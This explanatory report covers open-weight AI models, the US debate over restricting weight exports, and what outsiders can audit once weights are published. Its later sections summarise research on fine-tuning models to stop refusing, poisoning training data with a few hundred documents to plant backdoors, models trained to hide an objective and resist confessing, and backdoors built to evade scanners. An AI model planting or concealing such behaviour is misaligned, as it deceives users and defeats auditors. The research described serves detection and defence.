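# Open-weight AI, transparency and the US debate over banning the export of model weights

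## What are model weights, and what would it mean to ban their export?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, inspect and run it on their own computers. Most leading Chinese developers release their models this way, while the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet. Supporters of open weights argue that publication lets outsiders check the models and prevents a few companies or governments from controlling a powerful technology. Critics answer that nobody can recall a published model, and that criminals and rival states can download it as easily as researchers can.

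In the United States, the dispute has become partly about export law, because the government already restricts foreign sales of the chips used to train these models and could try to restrict the models too. But "banning" the export of weights can mean any of four policies, which apply to different people. Telling them apart requires a rough understanding of what weights are and how US export controls work.

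### How training produces weights

A language model takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It does this through a long series of multiplications and additions. The model's architecture fixes the order of these calculations, and the weights are the numbers used in them. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, and no programmer chooses them. All Things Open, a site for open-source developers, wrote in November 2024 that this differs from ordinary software because a compiler translates explicit instructions written by a person, while training data shape a model only through the patterns they contain.

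Training usually starts from random weights. The computer feeds the model a passage, looks at the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really comes next, and calculates the loss, *L* = −log *p*. The loss is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows as *p* shrinks. Calculus then gives, for each weight *w*, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program moves every weight a little that way:

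*w*(new) = *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on rewards, which teaches it to follow instructions and to decline some requests. The tendency to decline is stored in the weights, like everything else the model has learned.

As a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far less computation, about two operations per weight for each token of output. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 200 gigabytes, so they fit on a portable drive. Anyone who has that file and knows the architecture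 can run the model on a handful of data-centre chips, and small models can run on a laptop.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little longer on new examples. Training the model above on ten million more tokens would take about a millionth of the original computation, and some methods reduce that further by adjusting only a small set of added weights. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes, while someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing requests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training and standard tests often missed the change.

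Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts many questions to the stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models to get a small, cheap model with some of the ability of a large one, but it causes trouble when they do it with a competitor's. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in October 2026 that others had tried this on an industrial scale. Distillers need only the stronger model's answers, which any customer can buy, so a ban on exporting the weights does not stop them.

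### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers customers hosted access. Customers send text over the internet, and the provider's computers run the model and return the answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, works this way. Because every request passes through machines the provider controls, the provider can filter requests, keep logs, close an account or withdraw the model.

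GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a current open-weight model. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of such models, gives its release date as 4 September 2026 and counted about 410,000 downloads within weeks. Whoever has downloaded it can run it, fine-tune it and pass it on, and Z.ai has no way to see what they do with it or to switch it off. (Cloud companies sell hosted access to open-weight models too, so plenty of people use them without downloading anything.)

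What a user may lawfully do depends on the licence, which can vary even between one company's models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, but released its successor, GLM-5.3, under Z.ai's own licence. It is doubtful that such terms restrain users much. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese users used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbade.

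Open-source AI is a stricter label, at least on paper. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since the 1990s, published version 1.0 of its *Open Source AI Definition* in October 2024. To qualify, a developer must leave everyone free to use the system for any purpose, study it, change it and share it, and must supply the materials that make those freedoms real. InfoQ (2024) lists three:

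- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the complete source code for processing the data and training the model;
- information about the training data, including where they came from and how the developer selected, labelled and processed them.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) requires developers to describe their training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require them to release every training text, because copyright and privacy law often prevent this, but its commentary on the definition does call for all the data that a developer can legally share. OSI applies the same conditions to the term "open source weights", so weights released on their own do not qualify, however permissive their licence.

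Few well-known models meet the definition. The Decoder reported when it appeared that Meta's Llama, for years the best-known open-weight family in the West, did not qualify. OLMo does qualify, and its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes the weights together with the training data, the code and intermediate versions saved during training.

Journalists and politicians nonetheless call nearly any downloadable model "open source," whether or not its training code and data are public. The difference matters for this debate because, as Özcan and colleagues observe, outsiders can repurpose a model with the weights alone but cannot reproduce it without the training code and data. A typical open-weight release therefore provides most of what someone needs to misuse the model, but only part of what an auditor would want.

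### Who publishes weights at the end of 2026

Chinese companies dominate the supply of open-weight models. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, names DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai among the important suppliers. Nearly all leading Chinese models come with open weights, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*.

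In October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed restricting exports of the country's most advanced models, with thresholds that include 10²⁶ training operations and two trillion parameters. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters of the listed technologies had to start registering immediately, before any final rule existed. The commerce ministry said the restrictions would not cover hosted access to certain AI services, so the draft distinguishes between exporting a model's weights and providing hosted access to it.

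The main European publisher of open-weight models is the French company Mistral, which releases the weights of some models and keeps others proprietary. Around the start of December 2026 it was still releasing small open models such as Clipstral, a model for searching images, video and text.

American publishers of open-weight models vary in how much they release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Meta publishes selected smaller models but holds back its most advanced systems. IBM publishes the Granite family, and the Allen Institute publishes OLMo. The chipmaker Nvidia is probably the most committed large company. It sells the hardware that open models run on, so it has a commercial interest in their spread. It announced its Nemotron 4 family in December 2026, with the first model due in early 2027, according to Mint's *Nvidia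 launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*. Amazon presented its first open-weight model at about the same time.

The flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is even more restricted. The National Law Review reported that in July 2026 only approved American institutions could use it. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, estimated that open models trail the best closed models by two to five months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* news feed in December.

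The popularity of Chinese models depends heavily on how it is measured. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, citing the broadcaster CNBC, reports usage on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many different models. Chinese laboratories accounted for 73% of tokens there in the latest week tracked as of 3 December 2026, and American ones for 19%. But the same article cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in which American models had 81% of the app download market in the third quarter. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and have good reason to care about price, and its token counts do not separate open-weight models from closed ones. Its figures therefore show that Chinese models are popular with one kind of developer, but are weak evidence about the public at large.

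### The basics of US export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Congress gave it this power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and BIS sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules have never applied only to physical shipments. They also cover software, source code and the electronic transmission of technical data that are not public, as Tech Policy Press noted in *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*.

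Sending a controlled item out of the country, including by email, is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also legally counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or someone with refugee or asylum status. If model weights were controlled technology, a laboratory in California might need a licence before letting an engineer on a work visa handle them.

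Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS classifies sensitive items on the Commerce Control List by five-character codes. In 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. BIS created that code in January 2025 for the weights of advanced closed models and removed it on 19 November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Weights therefore have no entry of their own on the list at the end of 2026.

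BIS can still require licences to export them to particular companies, by putting those companies on its Entity List, or for particular uses, such as military intelligence. It can also send a single company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence for specified exports. BIS does not have to publish these letters, so competitors and customers may learn of them late or from the press.

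A licence is permission for a particular export. The exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments and may approve the application, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. For some items and destinations, the regulations give the likely decision in advance. A "presumption of denial" means the applicant should expect a refusal. People who wilfully violate the rules risk up to twenty years in prison.

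AI models fit awkwardly into the EAR for two reasons. The first is that the EAR exclude most published technology and software, meaning anything made available to the public without restriction, and open-weight developers publish their weights. The second concerns services. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. The law firm WilmerHale describes this position in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and considers the November 2026 rule on chips a departure from it. Hosted access to a model looks similar, because the customer receives answers but not the weights.

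### Four policies that people call a ban

An argument for one of these policies may not support another. Someone who worries about distillation has a reason to limit hosted access, and someone who worries about terrorists downloading a model has a reason to limit publication, but neither concern supports the other restriction.

The narrowest policy is to stop the transfer of closed weights abroad. It applies to developers that keep their weights secret and to the cloud companies that store them, and it aims to keep rival states and firms from obtaining a frontier model as a file they can run and alter. The short-lived code 4E091 was a control of this type. Such a control places no requirements on anyone who publishes weights, and developers of closed models already have commercial reasons to guard the file.

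A ban on publication goes much further. It would bind American developers that want to release weights, from Nvidia to a university group, and would aim to keep dangerous capability from anyone who might misuse it, at home or abroad. People also call this an export ban, with some reason, because anyone in any country can download a file from a public website. A strict export ban on open weights would in practice also forbid publishing them inside the United States, because a developer can hardly limit posted weights to Americans when a single person could pass on a copy. No such ban is in force at the end of 2026, but the industry takes the prospect seriously. Mint reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, backed an open letter in July that urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models.

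The government can also bar the provider of a closed model from giving foreigners hosted access, which affects all of its foreign customers. The aim is to stop adversaries from using the model or distilling its capabilities without ever holding its weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes such an order, which the Commerce Department issued to Anthropic in June 2026 and which covered foreign persons both inside and outside the United States.

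The remaining policy concerns models entering the country. A rule against using foreign open-weight models would bind American companies, public bodies and perhaps individuals, to prevent dependence on Chinese suppliers and hidden weaknesses in sensitive systems. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, describes officials weighing procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings instead of an outright ban. It adds that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List the year before. That list governs what others may supply to a listed company, so listing the laboratories would probably discourage downloads of their models more than forbid them. Zhou found that, as of mid-October 2026, Washington had listed no Chinese company over its open-weight models.

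## What can outsiders check when a model's weights are published?

The case for open weights rests partly on safety. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that 25 companies and organisations signed in July, argues that publication lets many people examine a model and find and fix its weaknesses, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Someone with the weights can answer questions about a model's behaviour that a customer of a hosted service cannot, but learns little about how the developer made the model.

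### Four levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses terms from software testing to describe levels of access. Black-box access means sending inputs to a system and studying the outputs, which any customer with hosted access can do. White-box access adds the weights, the calculations inside the model and the freedom to fine-tune it. Grey-box access falls between the two. The paper also introduces the term outside-the-box access for material about the system's development and use, such as training data, source code and internal test results. It helps to divide this last category in the debate over open weights, because a few developers publish their code and data, while internal records mostly stay private.

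| What the outsider has | What the outsider can test | What the outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | How the service answers or refuses particular requests today | That the same model will answer next week; nearly everything about its internals and its making |
| Weights | How this exact file behaves, what happens inside it, how easily fine-tuning changes it | What the developer trained it on, who did the work, what internal tests found |
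| Weights, code and data | What the data contain; whether the recipe gives a similar model, if the outsider can afford to run it | That these are the data the developer really used; how the developer tested the model |
| Records of testing and deployment | Whether the developer ran the tests it reports; which settings and filters the hosted version uses | That the records are complete and honest |

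*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats hosted access as the minimum for an audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the system itself and lets auditors query a model as often as they like. For example, an auditor can rerun a hiring model with the applicants' names switched, which nobody can do with a company's past hiring decisions. However, the provider still controls the model, and the auditor may see only its text output.

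Outsiders need the developer's consent for anything beyond hosted access to a closed model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators rarely or never receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training and deployment. A developer could permit deep inspection without publishing anything. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes an arrangement in which auditors run any analysis they like on the system but cannot copy the weights. Once the weights are published, outsiders have white-box access without needing the developer's permission.

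### What the weights add

A downloaded file does not change, so two laboratories can test exactly the same model. They can compare checksums (short codes calculated from a file) to confirm that their copies match, ask the same questions with the same settings, and look for an error in their methods if the results differ. With a hosted model, they could not be sure that the provider had not updated it between tests. Anyone with the weights can also test the model for dangerous answers in private without asking permission, as long as the licence allows it. An auditor who does this with a hosted model may break the terms of service and lose the account.

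Researchers with the weights can also study a model's activations, the numbers that each layer calculates as it processes a text. Unlike the weights, activations change with each text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes an attempt to work out from activations what a model had learned in fine-tuning, without looking at the fine-tuning data. The researchers examined 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven existing models of 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, and others had learned to give risky financial advice or hide a secret word.

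The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary texts through each fine-tuned model and through its original. At each of the first five token positions *j*, they recorded the activations *h* in the middle layer and averaged the difference over all the texts:

δ(*j*) = average of [ *h*(*j*, fine-tuned) − *h*(*j*, original) ]

The average difference in activations pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model fine-tuned on text about cakes, the researchers translated the difference into tokens and got words such as "culinary". When they added the difference to a fine-tuned model's activations as it answered unrelated questions, its answers resembled the fine-tuning data. They then asked an AI agent to use these results to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. It did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose as agents that could only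 chat with the models, and over 30 times better on specific details.

This method requires both the original model and the fine-tuned one, so outsiders can't use it when a developer publishes only the final version. The results also came from models fine-tuned on unusually narrow material. Mixing in ordinary training text removed most of the signal, and the researchers suspect that the signal came from a form of overfitting. Commercial developers fine-tune on much broader material, so the signal would probably be weaker in their models.

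Weights also let researchers calculate the exact probability that a model will continue a passage word for word, which is useful in copyright disputes. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured the memorisation of 200 books in 14 models. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first *Harry Potter* novel so thoroughly that the novel's opening words were enough to extract nearly the whole book. These results do not support the sweeping claims about memorisation that both sides had made in copyright lawsuits.

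Published weights can even help to check a hosted service. A dishonest provider of an open-weight model could send some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one. *API-TAIL* (2026), from a company called TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to catch this. The auditor sends 200 prompts to the service, runs the advertised model locally, and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

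*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ²

The sums run over the tokens of the answer. For each token, *s* is the negative log of the probability that the advertised model gives it, *H* is the expected value of *s*, and σ² is its variance. Honest providers use different settings, so the auditor first adjusts the temperature (which controls how random the output is) until the scores centre on zero. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with the range that honest providers' settings produce.

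The researchers tried this on 26 honest services offering one of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and no service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They then replaced a tenth of the answers with another model's. In 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time. In one combination, which used ordinary user settings, it never detected answers from the previous Qwen release as served on the developer's own platform. The researchers made these mixtures themselves, so the results don't show how often providers cheat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), an earlier study of the same problem, concluded that no software method works reliably against a determined provider. Outsiders cannot run this test on a closed model because they have no copy to compare with.

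### What outsiders cannot learn from the weights

Testing the published file does not test the service that most people use. *API-TAIL* fully checked 36 services and chose 26 for its main test. The other ten ran a heavily compressed version of the model, inserted hidden instructions before the user's text, or ignored the temperature the user requested. Even the model developer's own service applied a setting that discourages repetition. Filters can also make a service safer than the published file alone.

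The weights do not include a list of the training data. If a model can reproduce a novel almost word for word, that is strong evidence that the developer trained on its text, though long extracts quoted across the web could explain some of it. Outsiders still cannot tell from this where the developer got the text or whether it had a licence. Failure to reproduce a book is weak evidence that the developer left it out, because models learn from far more text than they can recite. Nobody can tell from the weights who wrote and rated the training examples, or what the developer paid them.

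Published weights also don't reveal the developer's internal test results. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without publishing any assessment against its own safety framework. Outsiders could run their own tests on those models, but they could not find out what Meta had tested, what it had found, or whether it had followed the framework.

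*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) goes further and argues that outsiders cannot verify any safety claims without the training data and the methods used after initial training. That seems too strong, because anyone with the weights can test a developer's claim that its model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. But the argument holds for claims about how a developer made a model safe, for example by removing hazardous biology papers from the training data.

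### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer announces a high score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and says it never trained the model on those questions. The second claim matters because a model trained on the questions and answers can score well from memory.

A customer with hosted access can type the beginning of each question and see whether the model completes it correctly. This costs little, but the provider usually puts the customer's text into a chat format and may block long verbatim passages. Either could hide what the model has memorised.

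With the weights, a researcher can remove the chat format and test whether a model has memorized a benchmark. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each question, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of these incomplete questions. On a newer benchmark, released after the model, Qwen completed none of the questions, which suggests that it had memorized MATH-500 and wasn't just good at guessing how mathematics questions end.

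Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen further while rewarding its answers at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose, even though random rewards cannot teach mathematics. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in its training data, correct rewards reliably improved its performance but random rewards did not. Most likely, training with random rewards had brought out answers Qwen had already memorised. An outsider could not have run this experiment without the weights.

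These results would refute a claim that the developer had never trained Qwen2.5 on MATH-500. The developer may well have done so by accident, since people post benchmark questions and solutions online. Llama's low score does not prove that its training data excluded the benchmark, because the model could have been trained on the questions without memorising them. Even good tests on weights therefore cannot confirm a developer's claim that it did not train on a benchmark, though they can disprove it.

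If the developer also publishes its data and code, outsiders can search the data for the questions and for close copies. Paraphrases and translations are harder to find. To check whether the developer published everything it used, an auditor could retrain the model and compare, but a full training run costs far too much for most auditors. If the developer has saved intermediate versions, as the Allen Institute does for OLMo, a cheaper check is to resume training from one of them on the published data and see whether the result comes close to the next saved version.

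Internal records would help with the remaining questions. Logs would show which files the training program read, and staff messages might show that someone commissioned practice questions modelled on the benchmark. An auditor would still have to trust that nobody had deleted anything, though lying in formal records carries legal risks that publishing an optimistic blog post may not.

### How much developers disclose

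Developers could search their own data for benchmark questions and publish the result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies and found that none had done so adequately. The index, by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, awards one point for each of 100 disclosures. Of these, 34 concern how the model is made, including data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and what the company does about harm.

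Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two team members scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and every company could contest its marks. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. That fall probably exaggerates the change in company behaviour, because the researchers replaced or altered all but nine of the indicators and made several stricter. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

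Companies with open flagship models did better on average. The group averages that Wan and colleagues report imply about 50 points for the five open developers and 35 for the eight closed ones. But IBM accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the other four open developers average about 39, slightly below the mean for all 13 companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, the best-known open developers of the time, averaged around 30. (The paper also gives 25 for these three, which fits its other figures less well.)

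The scores by subject vary more. The table gives the share of available points that six of the companies earned.

| Company | Flagship weights | How it acquired data | Model information | Risks | Safety measures in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Meta | Open | 33% | 75% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 17% | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| Alibaba | Open | 17% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
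| Anthropic | Closed | 25% | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 8% | 0% | 60% | 80% |

The three famous open developers disclosed much more than Anthropic and OpenAI about the models themselves, such as their size and architecture, which are hard to hide once the weights are public. They disclosed less than those two companies about risks and safety measures. This seriously weakens the claim that open weights bring transparency, because outsiders need internal safety results as well as weights to judge whether a release was responsible. Outsiders can make up for some of the missing information by running their own tests, which they cannot do as freely on a closed model.

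The index measures what companies disclosed about their flagship models as of May 2025, but not whether the disclosures are true. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not submit reports, which may have lowered their scores, because companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Nvidia, which published the July letter, declined to take part. Companies remained most secretive about training data. Eight earned no points for describing the size, contents or availability of their data, although the EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of it. Only IBM released code that others could use to train and run its model.

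### Models advertised as open

Critics use "open-washing" to mean marketing a system as open while withholding what others would need to examine or reuse it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) says such marketing may be meant to influence policymakers and regulators as well as consumers. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), which grades releases by their contents, reports that developers mostly withhold their training data and the human feedback they collect from chatbots, and often withhold what others would need to reproduce their evaluation results. A release with weights and training methods but no training data can still earn the framework's "Open Model" grade, so the grade may not clear up confusion about what "open" means.

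Full release is possible even for strong models. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published both the Boltz-1 model, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, and its training data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* describes the model's performance as state of the art.

But users have been moving towards models that disclose less. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. The share of downloads that were of models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. In 2025, models with open weights but no such disclosure overtook truly open-source models for the first time. The decline is partly due to a change in the kinds of models people download. The popular models of the early years were mostly small tools for classifying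 and searching text, while later users wanted large models that generate text and images, whose developers have more to lose from revealing their data. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. Even so, an auditor has less information about the typical open model downloaded now than in 2022.

It is less clear how many people the label misleads. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, found that members knew that releases lacked data and code. Most did not much mind, because they could never afford to retrain a large model. Since these members are enthusiasts, the study doesn't show what a legislator or a hospital's purchasing department understands when a company calls its model open source.

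### Weights compared with source code

NVIDIA and its co-signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which they say proved that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. A programmer reviewing open-source software can find the code that checks passwords, follow what happens to a wrong one, and spot any line that lets it through. She can fix that line, and others can read the fix. For some programs, she can also compile the source and confirm that the result matches the program the company distributes.

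Weights do not allow this kind of review, because no single weight has a meaning that a person could read, and any one behaviour may depend on millions of them. *If open source is to win, it must go public* contrasts "source", which used to mean the complete blueprint, with open weights, which are only the finished product. In that respect, weights are closer to a compiled program, which people can run but can hardly read.

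Weights are easier to work with than most compiled programs, however. Users can change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples, and researchers can measure how each internal number affects the output. The analogy with open-source software therefore holds for running, adapting and independently testing a model, which is much of what the letter's signatories want. It does not hold for finding faults by reading the weights or proving that a repair has worked.

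Anyone can compare two versions of a program's source code line by line to see what changed. Comparing two versions of a model's weights is less informative because almost every weight may differ slightly. Even the comparison of activations described above recovers only the general subject of the fine-tuning, not a list of changes. A developer that retrains a model to remove a fault can only test it again and hope that the tests cover the cases that matter. Publishing the code and data helps because reviewers can then read the training program and search the training data, but they still have to run the model to find out what it does.

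## Does being able to inspect a model make it trustworthy?

Nvidia's July letter argues that publication makes models safer because many people can examine them. For that to give a hospital or a ministry good reason to trust a particular open-weight model, four things must be true:

1. Outsiders can inspect the published weights.
2. Someone competent does inspect them.
3. Inspection finds the serious faults.
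4. Users act on the findings.

Outsiders can run and probe a published model, but they cannot read its weights the way a programmer reads code. The rest of the argument that inspection makes a model trustworthy is less certain.

### Who inspects published models

Specialists do examine the best-known models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, has evaluated releases from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. CAISI (2026) published its findings on GLM-5.2 a month after the model came out. But the public may not hear about every test. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do.

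Obscure models probably get much less attention. Anyone can upload a fine-tuned version of a well-known model to Hugging Face, and a government laboratory has little reason to examine an unknown developer's variant with a few hundred downloads. Even the malware scanning in Microsoft's own model catalogue is for "high-visibility models", according to the company's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

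### Can auditors find hidden behaviour?

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. The model behaves normally otherwise, so ordinary tests miss the backdoor unless a tester happens to use the trigger. A developer could plant one, but so could an outsider who gets text into the training data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much text an outsider would need to poison a model. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough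 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for the largest models tested, or about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion. Publishing the data would not make the poisoned documents easy to find. The experiment used a harmless behaviour and models much smaller than today's best. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Still, the result suggests that an honest developer could unknowingly publish a model with a backdoor.

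Auditors have had some success at finding models' hidden aims. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, while the team that failed had only hosted access. This supports giving auditors deeper access, but it does not show that the weights alone would have been enough, and most open-weight developers withhold their training data.

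People cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

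| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| A tool that gave the model many pieces of raw text to continue | 58.0% |
| A tool that made the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| A tool that wrote many different openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A tool that altered activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

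Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse than these prompting tools. On the models easiest to audit, the five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The internal tools struggled partly because models under the "honesty" treatment often produced confessions to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on those.

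Weights can still help an auditor. The most successful tool sent the model raw text without any chat format, which is easiest for someone who has the weights. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable investigator would probably do better. Other features of the study may make auditing look easier than it is. The agent had ten guesses and could get nine wrong without penalty. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours implanted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually during training.

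### Scanners for backdoors

An automatic scanner for backdoors would be more practical than a long investigation. Microsoft's scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. It gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, looks for strings that dominate the model's attention or make its output unusually predictable, and ranks them as possible triggers. The user doesn't need to know anything about the backdoor in advance but does need the model's files.

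*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time.

False alarms matter because backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 on a public site has a backdoor, and that the scanner catches 87.8% of those but also flags 1% of clean models. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is then:

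(0.878 × 0.001) / (0.878 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 8%

About eleven of every twelve alarms would be false, and someone would have to investigate each one. The numbers for rarity and false alarms are assumptions, but a scanner for a large public library would need an extremely low false-alarm rate to be of much use on its own.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well on backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, and recommends it as one defence among several. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter wrote 512 texts freely, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor. This suggests that some models leak very little about their backdoors, though it was not a full test of the scanner because Microsoft prompts the model in a more targeted way.

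In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a harder and much larger test with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion weights. The auditor has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy to compare with. A careful company that downloads an open-weight model is in roughly the same position. The simplest method did best. It ranked about 24,000 tokens by how often each one set off the misbehaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17.

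Even those figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers put the planted trigger on the list of candidates. An auditor searching for an unknown phrase of several words would have far more possibilities to try. In models that are easy to talk out of their safety training, many random tokens also set off the misbehaviour, which hid the real trigger. Some backdoors used no special word. The model turned negative whenever a certain famous person came up, and an auditor would have to suspect this before testing for it. No method in the study reliably found every backdoor.

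An attacker can also prepare for a known scanner. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scan that reads the weights without running the model. On two small models, it found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had designed the backdoor to evade it. A clean scan therefore offers some reassurance about careless or accidental poisoning, but very little about poisoning by a competent intelligence service.

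### What testers found in Chinese models

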